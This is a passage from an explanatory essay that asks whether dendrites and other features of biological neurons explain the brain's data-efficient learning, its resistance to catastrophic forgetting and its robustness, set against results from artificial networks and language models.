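The clearest sign that brains use something other than gradual error correction comes from the hippocampus. Some of its neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from 27 initially silent neurons in mice running laps on a treadmill. When a neuron produced a plateau potential, a long-lasting calcium spike in its dendrites, it began to fire around that location on later laps, and a single plateau could be enough. Plateaus occurred on an average of 1.4 laps in neurons that became place cells naturally, and on about five laps in neurons where the researchers triggered them.

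The plateau strengthened inputs that had been active up to about three seconds before it or two seconds after it, whereas Hebbian rules usually cover only tens of milliseconds. Bittner and colleagues checked this by comparing mice running at different speeds, because a faster mouse covers more ground in the same time. Each extra 10 centimetres per second widened the region of increased voltage by about 25 centimetres, which implies a window of seconds.

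They then reproduced the effect in slices of brain tissue. Pairing an input with a simultaneous plateau five times roughly tripled the strength of the synapses. The effect faded as the interval between input and plateau grew, but the fitted curve implies that an input arriving one second before the plateau would still roughly double in strength. Blocking NMDA receptors removed 84 percent of the effect at an interval of three-quarters of a second.

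*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* extended this work to neurons that already had a place field, the part of the environment where a place cell fires. A plateau elsewhere could strengthen some inputs and weaken others. This moved the field towards the new location, so the rule can revise a memory as well as create one.

This is much faster than backpropagation, which takes many small steps, and it starts with an event in the dendrites. It also suits an animal that finds food once and needs to return to it. However, remembering a place after one visit is different from learning a general rule, such as how to form questions in English, from few examples. Gwern points out that large language models, too, often memorise whole pages of text after training on them once, which very few people can do after one reading.

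The mechanism may be fairly simple. In the model by Bittner and colleagues, each active synapse keeps a trace that fades over about a second, and the plateau sends a second signal through the cell. The more the two overlap, the more the synapse changes. A program could implement this with one extra number per weight and a switch for each unit. Deciding which events are worth storing is harder. Bittner and colleagues speculated that novelty, reward or punishment makes plateaus more likely. Storing new things this quickly also risks damaging old memories, so the brain must somehow protect them.

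### Different rules and different errors in one brain

A neuron may also follow more than one learning rule. In a 2025 study in *Science*, William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues tracked individual synapses while mice learned a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen when they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower, basal dendrites tended to strengthen when their activity coincided with the neuron's own spikes.

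An earlier paper, *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (Godenzini, Shai and Palmer, 2022), reported a similar division in mice taught to fear a sound. After the training, the sound produced stronger responses in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal ones.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* suggests that AI systems could, like neurons, use several learning rules within a single unit. Artificial networks typically apply one set of rules throughout. The experiments show that the rules differ, but not whether combining them allows learning from fewer examples than a single rule would. Nobody yet knows what quantity, if any, the combination minimises.

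The best evidence that dendrites carry individual teaching signals comes from Mark Harnett's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Such signals are hard to find because researchers rarely know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for an animal to improve. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing each neuron's role themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that more activity in the first group rotated the pattern towards a rewarded angle and more activity in the second rotated it away. All six mice learned the task.

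The team compared the activity in each neuron's apical dendrite with the amount expected from its cell body's activity. The first group's dendrites became more active, relative to their cell bodies, when the pattern moved the right way, while the second group's did so when it moved the wrong way. If every neuron had received the same success signal, both groups' dendrites should have become relatively more active when the pattern moved the right way. When the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that suppress apical dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning failed.

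*Nature* published the study in February 2026, and MIT quotes Harnett as calling it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The signals were modest. A program using the dendritic activity before the outcome could tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Suppressing the dendrites may also have disrupted the neurons' normal function, and Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell how much of the activity is a teaching signal and how much is computation.

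If the interpretation is right, the cortex solves credit assignment in a way that resembles backpropagation more than many neuroscientists thought possible. That makes the dendritic theories more credible, but it weakens the case that the brain has a fundamentally different and better method. Unlike the error signals in backpropagation, the dendritic signals followed changes in the error instead of its size, so two mice equally far from the target would produce different signals if one was approaching it and the other was moving away. It is unknown whether this speeds up learning.

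### Putting dendritic rules into machines

Attempts to use these ideas in AI are still small. *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (Kubo, 2026) added dendrites to a network that learns without ordinary backpropagation. In equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a stable state in response to an input. The program then nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, lets the network settle again, and repeats this with a nudge away from it. The difference between the two nudged states determines how each weight changes.

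Each of Kubo's dendritic units had eight branches for input from below and two for feedback from above. The networks had one or two layers of 256 units and learned to classify small black-and-white images. On handwritten digits, dendrites made no significant difference. On Japanese characters, they raised accuracy with equilibrium propagation from 88.5 to 90.0 percent, but the same dendritic network reached 91.9 percent with backpropagation through time, a standard method for networks whose activity changes over time. On images of clothing, the dendritic network scored 88.5 percent with equilibrium propagation and 89.3 percent with backpropagation.

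The dendrites therefore helped a brain-like rule get closer to backpropagation's performance without exceeding it. However, the networks with dendrites needed more passes through the training images than the version without them. Kubo did not test smaller training sets, so the study doesn't measure data efficiency directly.

Shen, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network*, tried something different. In their network, dendrites learn from examples in the prompt while all the weights stay fixed. The task is to work out a hidden formula from pairs of inputs *x* and answers *y*. After each pair, the state *u* of the apical compartment changes as follows:

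*new u = α × u + γ × (y − predicted y) × Wx*

The constant α sets how much of the old state remains, γ sets the speed of learning, and *W* is a fixed set of weights. Like the earlier rules, this one corrects errors, but it changes a dendrite's temporary state instead of synapses.

The dendritic network has about 750,000 parameters. When the formula had 20 unknown numbers and the network was given 40 examples, it explained 82 percent of the variation in the answers. A transformer with about a million parameters explained 99 percent. With 30 unknowns, half of the transformer's six training runs failed almost completely. With 40 or more unknowns, all six did, even with five times the original training. The dendritic network remained stable and still explained over half of the variation.

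This suggests that dendrites could adapt quickly without any change in their synapses. But the formula was linear, and the update is a classic method for learning linear formulas, so Shen and colleagues had built a good solution into the network. Ordinary algebra can recover 20 unknowns exactly from 20 suitable noise-free examples. The compartment also stores 384 numbers, whereas a compartment in most neuron models has a single voltage. The fixed weights came from backpropagation through time, so the brain-like part of the system still depended on the usual training method.

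### Is backpropagation the better algorithm?

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us", because it held far more knowledge than any person although the brain has perhaps a hundred times as many connections. Gwern, who quotes this remark, adds that in decades of work on biologically plausible learning rules, every proposal has performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well.

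However, GPT-4 was trained on far more text than any person reads. Hinton's comparison is also about parameter efficiency (how much a system learns per parameter), while the neuron-complexity argument is about data efficiency (how much it learns from a given amount of data). An algorithm can be good at one without being good at the other.

The brain and a language model do learn under very different conditions. A person with 100 trillion synapses who encounters 200 million words has 500,000 synapses for every word. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 22 tokens for every parameter. A model has to store a lot of information in relatively few connections, while a brain has many connections and little experience to learn from. Evolution may have found a learning rule that suits the brain's situation, and backpropagation's success in the opposite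 situation doesn't rule this out.

But people's data efficiency also depends on what they start with, so it isn't proof of a better rule either. Gwern argues that artificial networks learn from small datasets about as well as people or animals do when the comparison is fair. In one such comparison, people can't use their prior knowledge. In another, researchers raise chicks in virtual reality and train a transformer on similar visual experience. If Gwern is right, there may be no difference between the learning rules to explain. The BabyLM results are a reason for doubt, since models trained on about as many words as a child hears still struggle to form questions that five-year-olds can handle. But the child and the model differ in their built-in assumptions and previous experience as well as in their learning rules.

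## Do dendrites explain lifelong learning and robustness?

Dendrites probably help animals learn new things without losing old ones, but artificial networks can get much of the same protection from simple units. In the main artificial test, dendrite-like units worked best when combined with sparse activity, where only some units respond at a time. The evidence that dendrites improve robustness is weaker. Networks of simple units already match people at recognising many kinds of distorted pictures, though they usually need far more training pictures. The experiments that report a benefit from dendrites either found small gains or changed several things at once.

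### How new learning overwrites old

Consider a network with one output, two weights and no nonlinear function:

*y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*

In task A, both inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, are 1 and the output should be 2. If both weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, start at 0, backpropagation raises them equally to 1, because both inputs contribute equally to the output. In task B, *x₁* is 1, *x₂* is 0, and the output should be 0. The network produces 1, so training lowers *w₁* to 0. *w₂* stays at 1, because an input of 0 contributes nothing to the error. On task A, the network now produces 1 instead of 2.

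Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks perfectly, but training on task B does nothing to raise *w₂*. Alternating between the tasks would fix this. Each return to task A splits the remaining error between the two weights, and each return to task B sets *w₁* back to 0, so *w₂* climbs from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually 2. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, which has the same effect. Forgetting becomes a problem when the old examples are gone or impractical to repeat.

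Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can be severe. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, trained a small network on 20 tasks in a row. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. The network reached about 97 percent accuracy on each task just after learning it, but by the end its average over all 20 tasks was 33 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Adding 50 percent more parameters raised the average only to 35 percent.

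A common remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks:

*total error = error on new task + λ × [Ω₁(w₁ − old w₁)² + Ω₂(w₂ − old w₂)² + …]*

Here Ω is the estimated importance of each weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that λ and both importances are 1 in the two-weight example, and that the error on task B is the square of the output. Training then minimises *w₁² + (w₁ − 1)²*, which gives *w₁* = 0.5. The network produces 0.5 on task B, where it should produce 0, and 1.5 on task A, where it should produce 2. The penalty makes the network forget less of task A but also learn less of task B, and the network still doesn't find the perfect solution.

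Aryal's results show the same trade-off. Penalties raised the final average accuracy from 33 percent to between 73 and 80 percent, but the strongest penalty lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks from 97 to 85 percent.

### How a brain might protect its memories

If two tasks used different synapses, learning one could not damage the other. A neuron could keep the synapses separate by storing each task on a different dendritic branch. The best evidence for this comes from mice on a treadmill. In 2015 Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan reported that running forwards and running backwards set off calcium spikes on different branches of the same neurons in the motor cortex, and that each task strengthened synapses on its own branches. When the researchers switched off one type of inhibitory neuron, the two tasks often set off spikes on the same branches. Synapses that had grown stronger during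 the first task then weakened during the second, and the mice lost some of their improvement on the first task.

This experiment links separate dendritic branches to lasting memory in a living animal, which studies of artificial networks cannot do. But switching off inhibitory neurons also changes much else in the cortex, so the overlap between branches may not have been the only cause of the forgetting.

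Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, emphasise a slower process, the growth and loss of spines, which are the tiny bumps on a dendrite that carry most of its excitatory synapses. In adults the spines still change, though the branches hardly change shape. When an animal learns a new movement, its motor cortex grows more new spines and removes more old ones, and the new ones sometimes appear in clusters. Hu and colleagues suggest that stable spines preserve old memories while new learning takes place elsewhere on the dendrite. An artificial version would add and delete connections as it learned, instead of only changing the weights of a fixed set. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard with existing software and chips.

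Synapses may also protect memories by themselves. A weight in an ordinary artificial network is a single number, so changing it erases the old value. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed that a synapse resembles a row of beakers joined by tubes. The water level in the first beaker is the synapse's current strength. New experiences add or remove water there, and the level slowly evens out with those of larger beakers further along, whose levels change more gradually.

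Take two beakers, one of size 1 and one ten times as large, both filled to a level of 2 by long practice. A brief new experience empties the small one. Once the water has evened out, the level in both is:

*(1 × 0 + 10 × 2) / 11 = 1.82*

The synapse has recovered most of its old strength. A long series of similar experiences would eventually drain the large beaker too, so the synapse can still learn something new if the world has really changed. The drawback is that a single experience leaves little lasting trace.

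Benna and Fusi calculated that the number of memories such synapses can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew with the square root. A brain with 100 times as many synapses would therefore hold nearly 100 times as many memories, rather than 10 times. The calculation concerns unrelated random memories, so it doesn't show how well the synapses would preserve a skill like playing the piano.

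If people keep their memories this way, that supports the neuron-complexity argument in a broad sense, since the synapse is part of the neuron. But a program could copy the mechanism without simulating the whole cell, by storing a few extra numbers for each weight. Methods that estimate each weight's importance already store at least one.

### A network with context-sensitive dendrites

The main test of dendrites in continual learning is *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022), by a team led by Numenta, a company that bases AI on neuroscience. A spike in a lower dendrite can keep a neuron close to its firing threshold for up to half a second. From this, the team inferred that many dendrites detect the context and make the neuron more or less ready to respond, rather than carrying the main signal.

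Their artificial neuron has an ordinary weighted sum and a set of dendritic segments. The segments receive a separate list of numbers that represents the context, such as the current task. The output is:

*y = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b) × σ(d)*

The constant *b* is adjustable, and *d* is the response of whichever segment reacts most strongly to the context. The function σ turns *d* into a number between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum is 2 and *d* is 3, the output is 1.91. If *d* is −3, the output is 0.09. In each layer, a fixed number of units with the highest outputs then stay active, and the program sets the rest to zero. Backpropagation trains the whole system, but it changes only the weights of the active units and of the segment that supplied *d* in each. The network should therefore come to use different, partly overlapping subnetworks for different contexts.

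Iyer and colleagues first trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object and placing it somewhere. They compared the dendritic network with two ordinary ones that had more parameters:

| Network | Non-zero parameters | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Dendritic and sparse | 7.4 million | 87.5% |
| Ordinary | 8.0 million | 76.6% |
| Larger ordinary | 9.2 million | 73.1% |

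The ordinary networks had about 500,000 and 1.7 million more parameters than the dendritic network, so its better performance didn't come from being bigger. Its advantage was greatest on the hardest task, picking up and placing an object, where it succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the smaller ordinary network. When the team kept only the best of five training runs for each starting point, the averages were 95.6 and 88.2 percent.

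But the arm practised all ten tasks together, so this experiment tests how well a network handles competing tasks, not whether it forgets old ones. Although the dendritic network did better in the end, it had lower success rates than the ordinary one early in training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dendrites made learning faster.

The test of continual learning used scrambled digits, as in Aryal's study. The dendritic network was told during training which task each picture belonged to, and it averaged 94.6 percent accuracy after ten tasks in a row and 81.4 percent after 100. When it had to detect new tasks by itself, the averages fell to 94.3 and 76.9 percent. Task labels therefore made almost no difference with ten tasks but raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points with 100.

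During testing, the network received no task labels. The program compared each picture with the average picture from each earlier task and used the closest match as the context. This is a fairer test than supplying the label, but scrambled digits make the task easy to identify. Each scrambling moves the blank margins of the digits to different places, so the average pictures differ clearly between tasks. Someone moving from the piano to the violin gets an equally clear signal, but someone whose job changes gradually over several years does not.

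### How much did the dendrites contribute?

Iyer and colleagues also tested dendrites without sparse activity and sparse activity without dendrites. Each did better than chance, but the combination did much better than either. Adding more segments to each neuron raised accuracy only slightly, while making the activity less sparse reduced it sharply.

The segments are also expensive. The network had two layers of 2,048 neurons, and each neuron had one segment per task. If every segment receives a context of 784 numbers, one per pixel, then 100 tasks need:

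*4,096 neurons × 100 segments × 784 weights ≈ 321 million dendritic weights*

Even without sparse connections, the same layers would have about 6 million ordinary weights. Chavlis and Poirazi criticise this design for its very large number of trainable parameters. On ten tasks, the dendritic network outperformed deeper ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But a learner that needs a new segment on every neuron for each task would have to know in advance how many tasks it will meet, or keep adding segments.

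Simple units can produce a similar effect. Context-dependent gating, an earlier method from Masse and colleagues, assigns each task a fixed group of ordinary units and switches off the others. Iyer and colleagues' dendritic network did better than this method when there were many tasks. Both methods improved when combined with Synaptic Intelligence, which was inspired by the complexity of biological synapses and estimates how important each weight is. With this addition, the dendritic network reached 91.6 percent on 100 tasks, slightly less than context-dependent gating did. But gating needs a task label during testing, while the dendritic network infers the task from the picture.

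The useful part of the dendrite in these experiments is therefore a switch that depends on context. A dendrite is a natural place for such a switch in a brain, but a computer can implement it with a single multiplication, without a faithful model of a neuron. Even an ordinary unit can act as a switch if a strongly negative weight from a context input turns it off. The ordinary networks in the robot experiment received the task label and could have learned to do this, but training didn't find an equally good solution. This fits the weaker version of the neuron-complexity argument, in which simple units could do the job but standard training fails to make them do it.

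Chavlis and Poirazi tested a different difficulty by sorting the clothing pictures so that each training step used only one category, such as coats. They repeated the whole sequence 50 times. Their dendritic network with local inputs reached 59.7 percent accuracy, compared with 28.5 percent for the ordinary network. This gain is one of the largest in the study, but both networks reached roughly 90 percent when the pictures were shuffled. Because each category returned 50 times, the test measures tolerance of a bad training order more than the ability to keep a skill for years.

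The ordinary network in that test was also fully connected. In a sparse network, each new example affects fewer weights, which could reduce interference with or without dendrites. The reported results for this test don't include a randomly connected sparse network, so they can't show whether the benefit came from dendrites or from sparse connections.

### A biological mechanism that turned out to be statistics

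Aryal's study shows why such controls matter. The idea came from dendritic nanotubes, thin tubes that connect the dendrites of neighbouring neurons and can carry calcium between them. Since calcium helps determine which synapses change, the tubes might let neurons share information about which memories to protect. Aryal imitated this by adding temporary links that spread importance estimates between units.

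Links between units that were active together, the biologically motivated version, produced no significant improvement. Links between random units, which were meant as a control, raised the final accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The reason has little to do with biology. Random links pull every unit's importance towards the average:

*new importance = (1 − β) × old importance + β × average importance*

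If two units have importances of 1 and 9, setting β = 0.25 moves each a quarter of the way toward their average of 5, giving 2 and 8. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and use it when they have many noisy estimates, because extreme values are often partly due to chance. Applying the formula directly, without any links, gave 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.1 percent for the matching random links.

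A later experiment used a second method, which estimates importance from a sample of training examples. Noise explained much of the benefit there. Shrinkage raised accuracy by 19.6 points with ten examples per task, but lowered it by 0.4 points with 1,000. With a third method, shrinkage still raised accuracy by about one point at 1,000 examples, so noise doesn't explain all of the benefit. On a set of colour photographs where the networks forgot little, shrinkage reduced accuracy.

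Aryal did not test how real nanotubes work, and they may still help the brain store memories. But if the study had compared random links only with no links, its results from artificial networks would have seemed to support a biological mechanism.

### What language models do instead

Language models can also forget when further training changes their weights. Companies generally avoid this by keeping a released model's weights fixed and later training a new version, which can be trained on both old and new material. Between versions, a model adapts mainly through the text it is given. A user can put a long report or a whole codebase in the prompt, and memory features save notes from one session as text for use in another.

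A saved note can't overwrite anything in the weights, so notes are a safe way to store facts and preferences. But the model has to find the right note and use it correctly every time, and reading about a skill isn't the same as having practised it. Long prompts also require much more computation. Hu and colleagues point out that the computation for standard attention, the method by which a transformer relates tokens to each other, grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as much of this computation.

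Other methods do change the weights. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed networks whose parts update at different rates, so that the faster parts learn from recent text while the slower ones preserve older knowledge. This resembles Benna and Fusi's model of synapses, with whole blocks of a network in place of the beakers, and it doesn't involve dendrites.

Also in 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts by giving it a large store of memory entries and updating only the few most specific to those facts. The model's score on a test of general knowledge then fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they trained all the weights in the usual way. Like the results of Iyer and colleagues, this suggests that confining each change to a small part of the network prevents much of the forgetting, though Lin's model did this with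 simple units.

None of these methods depends on a dendritic idea. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues conceded that standard deep learning still outperforms dendrite-inspired systems on large tests of vision and language. These results don't show that simple units match human continual learning, because learning a batch of new facts or 100 scrambled versions of the same digits is much easier than learning from decades of varied experience. But dendrite-inspired systems haven't passed a harder test either, so these experiments give little reason to think that dendrites are what AI lacks.

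### Recognising distorted pictures

People can recognise a friend through a rainy window, but for years artificial networks failed at comparable tasks. If they failed because their units were too simple, more training data should not have fixed the problem. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) compared networks of point neurons with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the viewer then chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". In one experiment, the researchers replaced up to 35 percent of the pixels with black or white dots. In another, they warped the picture's shapes and outlines.

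Even children aged four to six recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained only on ImageNet. The children made more mistakes than adults, largely because they did badly on a few categories, such as clocks and knives. But distortion reduced their accuracy by almost the same proportion as the adults'. Robust vision therefore seems to develop early.

Networks trained on much larger datasets did as well as people, and sometimes better. This is a serious problem for the claim that robustness needs complex neurons, because more data overcame the networks' weakness while their units stayed simple.

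A difference in data efficiency remains. Huber and colleagues estimated how many pictures a child has seen by counting fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements. By this count, children aged 13 to 15 have seen about 779 million. The network closest to them in robustness processed 7.2 billion pictures during training, including repeats, or about nine times as many. If a child receives only one new picture a second, the ratio is nearly 30. These ratios are rough because a child sees a continuous scene and chooses where to look. One network trained on 14 million pictures was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. By one estimate, the child had seen a similar number, but the network had gone through its pictures many times.

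Even the largest ratio is tiny compared with the gap in language, so other differences, such as evolved assumptions about objects, could more easily explain the gap in vision.

The networks may also reach the same accuracy in a different way. Huber and colleagues showed pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 88 to 97 percent of the time, whatever the person's age. All the networks relied more on texture, including those trained on billions of pictures.

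Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested whether big networks look robust only because their training pictures already included blur and noise. They confirmed that such distortions are common in pictures from the web, so they designed six artificial ones that are very rare there, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of unrelated smaller pictures, or covering it with geometric shapes. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or outperformed the best people.

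That makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation. But models match people only on some kinds of distortion. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested leading vision-language models on English words and Chinese idioms that had been cut up or overlapped but that people could still read. The models read the clean text almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered text, often producing something unrelated. The study suggests that people benefit from knowing that written symbols consist of parts that follow rules. This would be a difference in priors, and a network of simple units could have a prior similar to the human one.

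### Do dendrites make networks more robust?

Chavlis and Poirazi added random noise to the clothing pictures and found that the performance of their dendritic networks declined more slowly than that of an ordinary network. However, they measured performance with efficiency scores, which combine accuracy with the size of the network and its training time. If the ordinary network with 535,040 weights and the dendritic network with 11,264, both described earlier, each needed ten passes through the data and recognised 80 percent of the pictures, the dendritic network would score 80 and the ordinary one 60. The scores show that the dendritic network copes well for its size, but not how many more noisy pictures it recognises.

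Xue, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Convolution for Noise Image Recognition*, reported plain accuracy. They modified convolutional networks so that, before a unit adds up the pixels in its patch, each pixel *x* changes according to the total *S* of the whole patch:

*new x = x + α × x × S*

The constant α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.1, a pixel of 1 becomes 1.5 in a bright patch whose pixels total 5, but only 1.1 in a dark patch whose pixels total 1. Xue and colleagues compare this to the way inputs interact on a dendrite. They expect the effect to weaken isolated noisy pixels, which have little in common with their surroundings.

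The researchers put the new units into three image classifiers, trained them on small colour photographs, and tested them with six kinds of noise. They report a relative improvement of 6 to 11 percent. Going by their accuracy figures, the average gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and the best network still recognised only about 40 percent of the noisy pictures. In three systems that also locate objects, scores rose by 0.9 to 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The gains appeared for most kinds of noise, so they may well be real, but they are small compared with the gains from larger training sets. Multiplying a pixel by its neighbours is also a simple operation that any network could include.

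The effect was much larger in a robot controller. *DS-VLA* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used spiking neurons with two branches each in the part of the system that produces movements. Each branch has its own memory, which fades at its own rate, and an inhibitory gate limits how much new input enters. The controller operated a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks. In the disturbed version of the tasks, the program added noise to the arm's movements for ten steps and reversed the gripper's open or close command.

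| Controller | Success undisturbed | Success disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| DS-VLA | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Best rival in each test | 97.1% | 39.5% |
| DS-VLA without the gate | 73.6% | about 66% |

The controller did worse than the best alternative when there was no disturbance, but succeeded more than twice as often after one. Its success rate fell to 46 percent under the longest and strongest disturbances.

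The version without the gate still did much better than the rivals after a disturbance, so the gate can't be the whole explanation. The dendrites may not explain the rest, because the controller also uses spikes and a memory of the robot's last 16 states, and it predicts each sequence of movements twice. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a version with the same gate and memory but with point neurons in place of the branches. The experiment disturbed the robot's actions, which affects what the robot sees next, so it measures recovery from mistakes more than recognition of altered inputs.

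### Robustness without dendrites

More varied training data has produced the clearest improvement, but it increases the amount of data a network needs. Copying how a child's vision develops might be more efficient. Newborns see a blurry world with little colour, and their sight sharpens over time. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes ordinary networks trained on pictures that follow a similar schedule. They recognised clean pictures about as well as comparison networks or better, and made significantly fewer errors on distorted ones. The natural order of the stages was important. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that this kind of training also makes networks rely more on shape, which is the other difference Huber and colleagues found.

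These results suggest that the way children see explains some of their robustness. That leaves less of the gap for dendrites to explain, though dendrites may still play a role in the brain.

Designers can also build knowledge of the visual system into a network. Hu and colleagues mention systems that copy some of the eye's wiring for motion and contrast. These matched vision transformers at classifying movement while using 90 percent less training data, which the review attributes to built-in structural shortcuts. Some of the systems include dendrite-like parts, so the result partly supports a role for dendrites, though the wiring may explain the reduction in data instead.

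### Deliberate alteration

Random noise and deliberate attacks are different problems. An adversarial attack changes a picture very slightly, in a way calculated to make a network misclassify it. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If random noise changes every input by 0.01, most of the effects cancel out, and the unit's total typically shifts by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that all the effects add up:

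*1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1*

The shift is about 30 times as large, even though each input changes by no more than before. A network can therefore be robust to noise and still be easy to fool.

Chavlis and Poirazi, Xue and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues tested robustness to noise or disturbed movements, not to attacks of this kind. In principle, a dendrite whose response levels off could limit the damage from a large change in one place, such as a sticker on a road sign. It's less clear how it would protect against tiny changes spread over all the branches.

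The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures to the training set. Another is to give the network a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues added a fixed stage like this to standard networks. It applied filters based on recordings from the cortex, then added random noise. The networks became much harder to fool with adversarial attacks, but only slightly better at handling ordinary distortions, and they lost some accuracy on clean pictures. The added stage imitated what cells in the cortex respond to, but did not model their dendrites.

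People and machines are harder to compare on deliberate attacks than on noise, because an attacker can calculate the most damaging change to an image for a network but not for a brain. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures altered to fool artificial networks, each for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations influenced what people reported seeing. Human vision is probably still much more resistant to such attacks, but some of its apparent advantage may exist because attackers cannot read a brain's weights.

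## Do evolution and earlier experience explain fast human learning?

Earlier experience explains much of why people learn new tasks quickly. When researchers removed familiar cues from a computer game, people took more than ten times as long to finish it. Language models that have trained on huge amounts of text can now learn unfamiliar games in as few moves as people. It is harder to explain how people build their own knowledge from so little data. Evolution must help, but the genome is too small to hold a trained network, so people probably inherit mainly a good way of learning rather than knowledge.

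### How a prior replaces examples

Someone who starts a new computer game has to work out its rules. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sets of rules. The right one predicts every outcome with certainty, while each wrong one gives whatever happens a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the odds in favour of the right set double with every outcome:

*odds after n outcomes = odds beforehand × 2ⁿ*

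A player who considers all 1,000 sets equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 999. Being 95 percent sure means odds of 19 to 1, so 2ⁿ must be at least 19 × 999 = 18,981, which takes 15 outcomes. If experience with other games narrows the choice to four sets, the player starts with odds of 1 to 3 and needs only six outcomes. Both players use the same learning rule and differ only in their priors. A bad prior slows learning, so a player who starts by giving the right set a chance of one in a million needs 25 outcomes.

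Each time prior knowledge halves the possibilities, this ideal learner needs roughly one fewer outcome. Real networks learn much less from each example, so a good starting point can reduce the number they need by far more.

### Taking away what people know

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on such knowledge. The researchers built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues but left the layout and the shortest route unchanged. They recruited 120 new players for each version and told them to finish quickly, without explaining the goal.

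| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders work in an unusual way | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces can be used | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
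| All of the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding where the objects were by adding decoys slowed players more than hiding what the objects meant. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. If the slowest players quit, the true slowdown was greater than the one measured.

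Prior knowledge therefore matters a lot, but it may not account for the whole gap. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the usual pictures and 6,500 without cues about what things were or did. A reinforcement learning algorithm needed about 4 million actions for either version. Hiding the cues thus reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

The players still knew plenty of other things, including that things fall, that objects persist, and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They didn't report how many actions they needed, so nobody knows how much of the 600-fold advantage would remain if people had no useful knowledge.

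The experiment doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn as children. People have to learn that keys open doors, but infants seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months, and they begin grouping things by similarity at three to five months. Players also did worst when they couldn't use these early abilities.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

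### Raising a network like a chick

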